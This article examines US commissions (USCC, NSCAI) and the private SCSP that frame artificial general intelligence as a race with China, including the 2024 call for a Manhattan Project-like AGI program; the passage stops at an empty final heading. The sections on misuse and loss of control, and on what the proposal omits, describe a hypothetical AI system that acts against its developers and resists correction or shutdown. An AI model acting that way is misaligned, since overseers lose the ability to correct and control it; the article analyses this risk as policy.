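# US commissions and advisory groups that cast artificial general intelligence as a race with China

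## The bodies, their powers and the terms they use

Since 2018 several advisory bodies in Washington have urged the United States to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. Congress set up most of them by law. One is a private body founded by the former leaders of a congressional commission. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first of its recommendations to Congress. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs.

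These bodies give advice but cannot pass laws or commit public money to programs. How seriously to take their advice depends on who chose the members, what evidence the members could obtain, and how they agreed on a text.

### What a congressional commission can do

American law does not define a congressional commission, so the Congressional Research Service, the research office that works for Congress, uses its own definition. Its *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as a temporary, independent body of several members that Congress establishes to advise or commemorate. Legislators appoint at least some of the members, and the body reports to Congress. By this definition, the Service counted 174 commissions in the laws of 1989 to 2025, including the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a commission for the centennial of Route 66.

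USCC is not in the catalog because Congress gave it no end date, and commissions must be temporary to be listed. The catalog does include the Trade Deficit Review Commission of 1998, whose staff and offices USCC took over. USCC has the other four features, so the label still fits it well enough.

A commission's recommendations are, in the words of the Congressional Research Service, "only advisory." Congress usually has no duty to act on them or even to reply. It can make exceptions by law, and did so five times for military base closures, setting fast-track procedures for handling each commission's list. USCC's founding statute has no such procedure. Its proposals take effect only if Congress passes a bill or executive branch officials act on them with powers they already hold.

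Congress sets up commissions because they can bring in expertise it lacks, study a subject that cuts across several committees, and give a proposal the credibility of bipartisan support. Critics say that legislators use them to avoid blame for hard decisions, and that commissioners may bring their own agendas. Both the case for commissions and the criticism apply to AI, a technical subject on which the people with the most expertise often have money or a career at stake.

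### The US-China Commission

Congress created USCC on October 30, 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved closer trade and wanted somebody to watch what followed. The statute, reprinted in USCC's *Charter*, directs the commission to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress on the national security implications" of trade and economic ties with China.

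The USCC has 12 members, who serve two-year terms. According to its *Fact Sheet*, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each select three, so Republicans and Democrats each pick six, whichever party controls Congress. The current chair, Randall Schriver, is a former assistant secretary of defense. The Senate's Republican leader reappointed him until the end of 2027, according to the USCC's *Commission Members*. Kuiken worked for years for the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who appointed him to the commission.

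Congress asked specifically for members with expertise in national security and US-China relations, but did not ask for expertise in AI. AI is also not among the eleven subjects that every annual report must cover. Congress last rewrote that list in 2014, and it ranges from weapons proliferation and currency management to the safety of imported food. The items closest to AI are China's military modernization and its cyber operations. Commissioners who write about AGI do so as specialists in China, trade or defense, under their general mandate, which includes technology transfers.

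The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. The statute allows them to take testimony, receive evidence, administer oaths and request information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies, but it gives them no power to subpoena witnesses. A permanent staff does the research and drafting. Leland Miller, a commissioner who runs the research firm China Beige Book, told ChinaTalk that staff members commonly push back when a commissioner's claim goes beyond the evidence. This is his account of his own institution, but the reports include many citations that readers can check.

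The report is due by December 1. Each commissioner has one vote, and a majority of the members makes a quorum. With all twelve present, neither party's appointees can pass a text alone on an ordinary majority vote. The commissioners approved the 2025 edition unanimously, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The latest edition, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026 with ten chapters, including one on the chips and models that make up the AI industry. The commissioners marked ten of its 30 recommendations as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). A unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties can accept a proposal, but much weaker evidence that the commissioners have judged a technology correctly.

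The commissioners must submit their report in both classified and unclassified form, and USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) explains that they place what they learn in briefings in one or the other, as appropriate. So a reader who finds the public evidence for a claim about China thin cannot rule out that the commissioners saw more. But nobody outside can check what they saw, and a proposal addressed to the public has to be supported by public evidence. The commissioners' access to China is also limited. In July 2026, after a fact-finding trip there, Kuiken said in a USCC press release that they had failed to secure many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. He called this "itself a data point." It is evidence about Chinese openness, but those companies' plans remain as unclear as before.

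### The AI commission and its private successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as a temporary body in a 2018 defense law, and the commission finished its work in October 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission dealt only with AI, which Congress defined broadly. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* recounts that the mandate covered technologies for tasks that need human-like perception, planning or learning, as well as technologies that "may learn and act autonomously."

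When the commission closed, most of its work continued under a new organization. Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on October 5, 2021, with Work and other former national security officials from both parties on its board, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Amanda Miller's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021) reported that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would continue with Schmidt's backing. SCSP was legally a company inside the Schmidt family's nonprofit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

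SCSP is not a government body, though the continuity of people makes it easy to mistake for one. Congress appoints nobody to its board and has given it no mandate, so it is free to choose its own purpose. SCSP's *The Special Competitive Studies Project* gives that purpose as seeing America organized to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030." While USCC's commissioners have a statutory duty to investigate the US-China relationship, SCSP's staff start from the premise that there is a contest with a set end date.

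### AGI, superintelligence and the race

In its plain meaning, AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A system that could replace competent programmers, accountants, chemists and other professionals would be a candidate for AGI, but to count as superintelligence it would have to far outperform the best people in nearly all of those professions.

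Neither term has a precise definition. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives much the same common definition of AGI and adds that definitions vary. It also traces an early definition, which already included military uses, to 1997 writing on international security. Under that definition, AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and people could use it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

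The definition a commission picks matters, according to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, because definitions and framings can affect both what policymakers put on their agenda and whether a legal rule is enforceable. It matters even more in a race to AGI, because the definition determines when the race is over. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he too thought "we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition or a test. A program to reach AGI first is out of date if they are right, and anyone who thinks they are wrong has to be able to say what is still missing.

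USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) is meant to give Congress plain-English definitions. The June edition's list of terms about AI models includes "AI slop" but not AGI or superintelligence. It mentions AGI under "embodied AI," meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles, which some Chinese scientists regard as a possible path to AGI. The longer October edition still has no entry for artificial general intelligence in its alphabetical place. The gap is odd because USCC had asked Congress for an AGI program two years earlier.

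The glossary is more useful for the industry's everyday terms. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Open models, or open-weight models, are those whose developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run and modify the models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model.

Race framing presents AI development as a contest with a rival in which the main goal is to arrive first. It is narrower than wanting to compete with China, since an official can favor limits on chip exports or more money for research without believing that everything depends on who reaches a given machine first. Race framing is compatible with openly admitting risk, as Sexton (2025) does in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way: "Building superintelligence is risky. Letting China build it first is even riskier."

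The race framing usually rests on a belief in first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power or wealth for whoever gets a technology first. For AGI, the reasoning tends to depend on self-improvement. Sexton describes a "singularity," the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself better than people can. If one country got there some months ahead of another, its systems would do the research that produces the next, better systems, and its lead would grow instead of closing. That lead is worth much less if rivals can erase it by copying, as they can through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The USCC glossary notes that Anthropic and OpenAI claim Chinese laboratories have done this to their models on a large scale.

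### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of a lasting loss of human control over events. AI could cause such harm in more than one way, and the most useful distinction for reading these reports is between misuse and loss of control.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI. A terrorist group might use a model to help design a pathogen, or a hostile state might use one to attack a power grid. In both cases the system does what its user wants. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. This could happen to well-meaning, well-funded American developers, even with no enemy involved.

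Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. A government can guard against misuse by protecting model weights from theft, restricting access to dangerous capabilities, and screening orders for hazardous biological material. A lead over China may also help if it keeps the strongest tools out of hostile hands. None of these measures makes a system obey its developers. For that, they need ways to test what it will do, limit what it can reach and shut it down, and they need time to do this work before they build the next one. A country that builds such a system first still risks losing control of it, and faces that risk before others do.

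A report can therefore discuss AI-enabled bioweapons at length and with real concern, yet leave out loss of control entirely. Someone who skims for the word "risk" would miss the omission. Warnings about ordinary unreliability can mislead in the same way. The USCC glossary warns that false outputs from AI models are especially serious in healthcare, law and finance. This is sensible advice about faulty products, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could stop a system that resisted correction.

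### Four questions for each report

The documents differ in length, age and purpose. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What do the authors propose?** A call for "leadership" in AI commits nobody to much. A request for a federal program, with contracts and a priority claim on supplies, is another thing, even when both appear under the heading of competition with China.

2. **What do they cite to show that China seeks AGI?** Evidence that China spends heavily on AI, or wants to lead in it, does not settle this. The Chinese scientists in USCC's glossary who see robots as a path to AGI are expressing a scientific opinion. A state program to build AGI would need evidence of its own, such as orders, budgets or statements from the leadership.

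3. **Which risks do they name?** Misuse, loss of control and plain malfunction count separately, and so does the risk that China gets there first, which in some arguments crowds out the rest.

4. **Does any recommendation address loss of control?** A warning in the body of a report asks nobody to do anything. Recommendations are the part that Congress can turn into law, so a danger that the authors describe in a chapter and drop from their list has had no effect on what they want done.

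## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

Section 1051 of the 2018 defense law that created NSCAI also set its agenda. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the commissioners had to examine national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use and ethical concerns. The legal definition of AI was broad enough to include AGI. One of its five parts, which NSCAI reprinted, covers any system "designed to think or act like a human."

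Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Besides Schmidt and Work, NSCAI's *Final Report* lists four who then held senior posts at large cloud computing providers: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The others came mostly from research institutes, investment firms and government.

The commissioners began work in spring 2019 and issued an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two more quarterly memorandums and a series of papers on COVID-19. They submitted the final report on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

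### The argument about China

The report opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They welcomed some kinds of competition and proposed racing together with partners toward goals such as new vaccines, but they wrote that "we must win" against China. They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade.

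The commissioners put the threat more strongly in some places than in others. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes them as saying that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within ten years if trends do not change. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the official summary of Chapter 9, is more careful. It acknowledges that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but says that the gap is closing quickly and that China has "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade. That assessment gives the United States good reason to invest without predicting that it will lose.

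The commissioners also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon." According to a draft NSCAI prepared in January 2021, the Soviet and American space programs ran separately, while Chinese and American AI researchers share projects, supply chains and people. The commissioners therefore wanted to loosen ties in selected sectors and leave the rest alone. Klein led her South China Morning Post story with their advice that the US compete head-on with China but not completely decouple.

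The draft's argument for first-mover advantage is about business. A company with more users collects more data, uses the data to improve its algorithms, and attracts still more users, until a few firms dominate. The commissioners feared that if those firms were Chinese, Beijing could harvest data abroad and gain the power to coerce other countries. This argument does not depend on a machine that improves itself. "Winning" here meant staying ahead across many technologies for a long time, with no fixed end point, which is a looser idea than getting to AGI first.

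### Spending and new institutions

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, and called the sum "a modest down payment." They suggested perhaps $35 billion more in federal investment and incentives to revive chip manufacturing in the United States. They also envisioned "hundreds of billions" in federal spending over the coming years. To show that the country could afford it, they pointed to the $10 billion that Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956. That is about $96 billion in 2021 money, compared with $75 billion for the research and chip proposals together. Congress has therefore spent on this scale before, though that doesn't show the money would be as well spent on AI.

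The more specific case for the chip money was that nearly all of the most advanced chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, a guide to the 16 chapters, sets the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics.

The commissioners' main organizational proposal was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, which would write a national technology strategy. The vice president would chair it, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day. Separate White House councils already handled security, economics and science, and the commissioners thought only the president or vice president could settle conflicts among them. They also proposed a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve to supply the government with technical staff, and they wanted the Defense Department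 and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

The commission's proposals would have greatly expanded government, but they were not a crash program to build one machine. The commissioners said in Chapter 9 that they were not calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan. Most of the money would have gone into research, chip factories and people, which are useful whether or not AGI is close. Schmidt, who signed the letter, later co-wrote a paper against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

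### What the evidence on China shows

The January 2021 draft cites the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in 2017. It also describes state support for "national champion" firms, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, which were expected to develop AI at home, serve state priorities and win markets abroad. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted to lead in AI and had picked companies to help them do it, but it doesn't show that they were succeeding.

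The summary of Chapter 9 cites advances in language processing and facial recognition, heavy investment in startups and "a trove of respected AI papers" as evidence of China's performance. It gives no figures for the investment or the papers, so readers can't use it to compare China with the United States or work out how fast the gap was closing. The commission also relied partly on work by its own chair, Schmidt, whose 2020 paper with Graham Allison on the same question appears in the draft's footnotes on China.

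The draft's figures on talent have a more basic problem. The draft warns that the best scientists might be staying home or going elsewhere, and a footnote supports this by reporting that 39 percent of international students declined American offers in 2018 in order to study at home and 59 percent did so in order to study in another country. Taken literally, the figures mean that 98 percent of international students turned American universities down that year, which can't be right. The percentages are probably shares of only the students who declined, in which case we can't tell from them how many did. They also cover all international students, not just those who are Chinese or study AI.

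The draft's chip figures are stronger, but they are evidence of American dependence on Asian factories, not of a Chinese lead. The Defense Department expected the American share of chip fabrication to fall from 40 percent in the 1990s to 8 percent by 2022. According to the draft, Taiwan, China and South Korea together accounted for 90 percent of high-volume advanced production. The single plant that worried Schmidt and Work was in Taiwan, not in China.

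The sources are reasonable evidence that China was a serious competitor across a broad range of AI and probably in second place, but weaker evidence that it was about to take first. They establish almost nothing about AGI, because facial recognition, 5G networks, shopping platforms and surveillance systems are all narrow applications. A state can aim to lead the world in all of them without trying to build a machine with general human ability.

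### What the commissioners wrote about AGI

The commissioners treated general intelligence as a direction for research. In the technical background chapter, NSCAI listed five frontiers for the next decade: teamwork between people and AI, new ways of learning, computing on small devices, better reasoning, and movement "toward more general artificial intelligence." On the last, the commissioners wrote that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human capabilities. They added in a footnote that systems trained for narrow tasks fail to generalize to related problems.

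They also wrote that forecasting AI is difficult, and that five years earlier few people would have foreseen software that could produce text almost indistinguishable from human prose. They cited the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. That line of research would soon make AGI a subject of political debate, and they offered it as a reason for caution about forecasts.

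No chapter is about AGI. The one-line summaries of the 16 chapters do not mention it, and Schmidt and Work did not include it among the areas they singled out for action in their letter. Their 2025 deadline was for getting existing kinds of AI into the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The call for a race to AGI specifically came later, from other people.

### Accidents, nuclear weapons and talks with rivals

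The charge that the commissioners put winning above safety does not hold up well on military accidents, which they discussed concretely. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the report's fourth chapter, explains how AI could start or widen a war that nobody wanted. A system might fail, two countries' systems might interact in untested ways, or a machine or a person might misread a signal. AI would also speed up fighting and leave commanders less time to calm things down. Just Security highlighted these dangers of unintended escalation as important conclusions of the report.

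The commissioners turned all of this into five recommendations:

1. Declare publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
2. Discuss AI and the stability of crises in the existing security dialogue with Russia, and create an equivalent dialogue with China.
3. Work with allies on standards for developing, testing and using AI-enabled weapons.
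4. Develop technical means of verifying future arms control agreements on such weapons.
5. Fund research on ways to stop the weapons from spreading.

Reliability and testing also have a chapter to themselves, the seventh, with recommendations on robust systems, evaluation and accountability.

The commissioners recommended a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, though they admitted that nobody could verify it. They argued that it could still help, because a country has less reason to automate its nuclear command if it is more confident that its rivals are not automating theirs. They had grounds for concern about both Russia and China. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make the pledge. The commissioners still thought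 AI should help nuclear command with early warning and with identifying false alarms.

The commission also considered verification when it argued against a global ban on autonomous weapons, but there it reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, that no military would give inspectors the access to weapon software they would need, and that promises from Russia or China would probably be "empty ones." Many people in arms control disagreed. As the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* explained, they doubt that anyone can trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war.

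The commissioners wanted a pledge on nuclear decisions but refused a ban on autonomous weapons, though neither could be verified. These positions are coherent, since American policy already left nuclear decisions to the president and the pledge would change nothing, while the ban would take away something the Pentagon wanted. But they mean that the commissioners favored restraint mainly where the United States had nothing to give up.

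The commissioners proposed two separate channels for talks with China. One would cover military AI and might lead to an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they encounter each other, modeled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The other would be a high-level dialogue on science and technology, where the two countries could cooperate on problems such as climate change and air complaints. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* for Chapter 9 explains that the channels were separate because talks about escalation needed to be insulated from the politics of the wider relationship. China had resisted a formal security dialogue for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest.

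The commissioners warned that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems" and leave people less time to oversee them. They expected Russia and China to give in to that pressure, partly because neither country had published rules like the Pentagon's. They trusted the United States to resist it through existing procedures, mainly a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. This trust is the weak point in their argument, because it is hard to see why a race would make other governments careless but not the United States. They were also urging the Pentagon to hurry. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarized their general message as a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war.

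The words "loss of control" appear in Chapter 4, in the recommendation on the spread of weapons, where the main worry is that unauthorized people will get hold of a weapon. The proposed remedies are features that stop them from using or reprogramming it, and the precedent is the lock on nuclear weapons whose design the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. None of the five recommendations addresses the separate problem of a capable system that resists correction by its own developers.

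### Commercial interests and closed meetings

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sell AI and cloud services and stood to gain if the government took the commission's advice. The commission called for more federal spending on AI, shared access to cloud computing and rapid adoption of AI by the Pentagon. Two chapters of its report bore directly on these companies' business: Chapter 2, on building the technical foundations for AI across the Defense Department, and Chapter 11, on research money and a national infrastructure for AI research.

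Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders among the commissioners were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress, because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. They may well have been right, though one would also expect suppliers to complain about a customer that was slow to adopt their products.

The commission answered such doubts by pointing to its breadth. The preface describes a diverse group of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals who worked across party lines, reached consensus, and consulted ethicists, diplomats and civil society groups in hundreds of discussions. Outsiders could check little of this at first, because the commission met in private.

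The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, began asking for the commission's records and access to its meetings in February 2019. EPIC says the commission opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public in its first year. The group sued on September 27, 2019, and its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to hand over existing documents on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records.

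The commission replied that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed on December 3, 2019. The government had asked him not to read the statute literally, a request he compared to "a stranger offering candy to a child," according to EPIC (2019). On June 1, 2020, he ruled that a body could be subject to both laws at once, because "no rule of law forced Congress to choose just one," as quoted by Law & Crime. From then on, the commission had to give advance notice of its meetings and hold them in public, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). The two sides settled in July 2021.

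EPIC (2021) says its lawsuit forced the commission to hold public meetings and disclose thousands of pages. In its preface, NSCAI does not mention the lawsuit and names transparency as one of its two guiding principles. It lists five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under information requests, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. These figures fit both accounts, but the court record favors EPIC's explanation of the cause, since the government had argued against disclosure and lost twice.

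The openness came too late to affect the commission's 27 initial judgments, which it published in its interim report of November 2019, before either ruling. The commission did hear from outside groups afterwards. GCRI, FLI and CHAI (2020), three organizations that study catastrophic risks and the safety of AI, praised the commission's papers on the pandemic and urged it to include infectious disease and other non-traditional threats in the final report.

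### What became law

The commissioners improved the chances that their recommendations would be adopted by drafting bills and executive orders and sending Congress proposals early. According to the final report's preface, Congress had already adopted "a number of" their recommendations in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. That act also ordered a task force to plan a national AI research resource, a system of shared computing and data similar to the infrastructure in Chapter 11.

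The proposal for chip factories advanced furthest. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than the $35 billion that Schmidt and Work had suggested. The subsidies had many other supporters, so the commission was only partly responsible for them.

The pledge on nuclear weapons advanced without a treaty when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in November 2024 that human beings should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. As the commissioners had expected, nobody can verify that commitment.

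## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program

On November 19, 2024, days after Biden and Xi made that statement, USCC asked Congress for a crash program to build AGI, which NSCAI had never proposed. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the summary of that year's annual report, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The first of those ten is for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

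The recommendation is about 130 words long and includes two specific requests. The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others." Federal agencies mostly depend on money that Congress appropriates each year, so this authority would let them promise a company steady business while it builds a data center. The commissioners also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." DX is the higher of two federal ratings that move defense orders ahead of others.

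### The definition of AGI

The commissioners said AGI is generally defined as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every area of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." On the day of the release, Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different goals. A model that matches competent professionals but performs worse than the best of them meets only the first half of the definition.

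The commissioners joined the two halves of their definition with "and," so, read strictly, it requires a system to meet both. The second half makes the first redundant, because a system that beats the sharpest minds at every task is already better than people in every domain. On this reading, the commissioners were asking for superintelligence and calling it AGI, which is commonly defined as only needing to match human ability. The difference would matter a great deal in a contract. A company could match human ability years before it could beat the sharpest minds at every task, and Congress would have no agreed way to tell whether it had received what it paid for.

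Some early press reports quote USCC's definition of AGI as saying that it would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. This wording appears in MeriTalk, The Washington Times (2024) and *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The summary now uses "surpass," as does the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. Three outlets are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake, and Lovely was already quoting "surpass" on release day, so USCC probably changed the text around then.

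It seems to have done so without a notice. The report's download page, *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), still listed no correction in August 2026. USCC does publish formal corrections, such as *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025), which fixes errors in a chart entry about a disinformation campaign. The commissioners almost certainly meant "surpass." "Usurp" means taking someone's place without the right to it, which is closer to what people fear when they talk about loss of control.

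### How a DX rating moves an order ahead

The rating is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to fill orders he considers necessary for national defense before any others. The Commerce Department runs this priority system for industrial goods and services. It explains the procedure in a training course, *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), and a flowchart, *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025).

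Suppose that an AGI program needs 10,000 AI chips from an American company that has already promised its entire output to commercial cloud firms.

1. **Officials approve the program.** The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has to determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. At present only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary approves the use of DX.
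2. **An agency places the order.** The order must carry the rating and a code for the program, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement certifying that the order is for national defense. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
3. **The chip company replies within ten working days.** It must accept an order for goods that it normally supplies, and it may not charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't meet the date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Its promises to the cloud firms are not a valid excuse.
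4. **The company rearranges its schedule.** Orders with the lower rating, DO, go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The cloud firms have to wait, and the regulation protects the company against their claims if it followed the rules.
5. **The company passes the rating on.** It places DX orders with its own American suppliers for whatever it needs to make the chips, and they must rearrange their schedules too.

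The lower rating, DO, is routine. The Defense Department rates about 400,000 contracts a year, and NDIA, a defense industry association, explains that the vast majority are DO and that very few programs receive DX. All DX orders rank equally, so the rating's value depends on its scarcity. If the secretary gave DX to everything in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem," AI orders would gain no advantage over one another and would compete on equal terms with the few military programs that already have it. DX also applies to orders for an approved program, so somebody would first have to decide which purchases belong to an "ecosystem."

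Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that a DX rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, for capacity in American data centers, and for AI models and electrical transformers. He acknowledged that the rating would not let the government seize private property, but thought it came close to "command-and-control powers." His account is best read as describing the most officials could do, since they would still have to place and pay for each order.

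The rating also has no force outside the United States. A DX order would bind an American chip designer but not the factories in Taiwan that make the most advanced chips. NSCAI had identified dependence on those factories as the main US weakness in hardware.

Congress extended the Defense Production Act in December 2025, but only until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The agency's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill introduced in that Congress that would extend the law for five more years and add conditions on when a president may use the priority powers. A program that takes many years would depend on Congress renewing the law each time it expires.

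### What the commissioners left out

The details do not appear elsewhere in the report. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in the sections that list the recommendation.

The AGI recommendation lacks the kind of detail the commissioners included in their fourth recommendation, on export controls. There they called for a task force with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security advisor and drawing members from five named departments and the intelligence agencies. They also wanted a 30-day deadline for telling Congress about certain export licenses.

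The commissioners gave no budget for the program. In May 2025 one of them, Michael Kuiken, estimated that it would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is less than the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work had wanted for federal AI research alone. Ball thought the commitment could conceivably reach hundreds of billions of dollars. With estimates this far apart, legislators could not tell how large a program the commissioners wanted.

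**Lead agency.** The text does not specify which agency would run the program. The secretary of defense is the only official mentioned, and his only task is to provide the rating. The choice of the Pentagon, the Energy Department or a new civilian agency would largely determine who could work on the program and who could use the result. In the same chapter, the commissioners assigned oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology to the health department and a plan for quantum supply chains to the White House science office.

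**Test of success.** The only candidate is the definition of AGI, which sets two different standards and comes with no method for measuring either.

The commissioners did not require anyone to test a system before building a stronger one, or say what results should stop the work or who could order a halt. This is the most serious omission, because the program's purpose is to build a system that outperforms the people who would have to control it. Their second recommendation, by contrast, was to close a customs exemption that lets small parcels enter the country with "less rigorous regulatory inspection."

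The recommendation has no provision against the theft of models or research. The closest provision is a separate recommendation to keep China-based investors off the boards of companies in strategic technology sectors. According to The Washington Times, Gladstone AI, a company that studied how such a project might work, concluded in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Gladstone relied on interviews, which outsiders can't easily check, but even a much smaller problem would undermine the plan, because if China can steal the results, the American program could fund China's AGI as well.

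### Where the proposal came from

The commissioners wrote that their chapter on emerging technologies drew on expert consultations, open sources and a hearing in February 2024. The hearing transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels, none of which was about AGI. The panels covered Chinese information technology in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and its progress in commercial applications.

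Jacob Helberg, who chaired the hearing with Michael Wessel, came close to discussing AGI in his opening statement but did not use the term. He described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that can solve any puzzle. He also argued that China, with four times the American population, could have four times the American economy just by matching American productivity. "So parity means the West is losing," he said, and "technology dominance should be our north star." A proposal to reach AGI first follows fairly naturally from this argument.

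According to Kuiken, however, the idea for the AGI program came from a commissioner, not a witness. He told Axios that he "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues, and he told ChinaTalk that Helberg and Cliff Sims, another commissioner, worked on the recommendation with him. The hearing transcript lists neither Kuiken nor Sims as a commissioner, so Helberg was probably the only one of the three on the commission at the time.

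Ball had suspected something similar during the week of the release. He wrote that the passage "reads to me like an insertion," since its phrasing did not match the rest of the report and the detailed section on AI did not justify it. He guessed that some of the commissioners had added it as a trial balloon. Kuiken's account supports the claim that it was inserted, but the trial balloon explanation is less convincing because he and others went on promoting the idea for months.

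All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They also voted on which ten recommendations were particularly important, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024). These votes show that the AGI proposal had real support, but a commissioner with doubts about it could still have voted for a report with 31 other recommendations.

Cleveland, who chaired the commission, did not mention AGI when she presented the report, even though its first recommendation was a Manhattan Project-like program to develop it. She said the technology recommendations dealt with export controls, controls on imported communications technology, reviews of outbound investment and coordination with partners. She had left the security findings to the vice chair, Reva Price, which may partly explain the omission.

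### How the commissioners defended it

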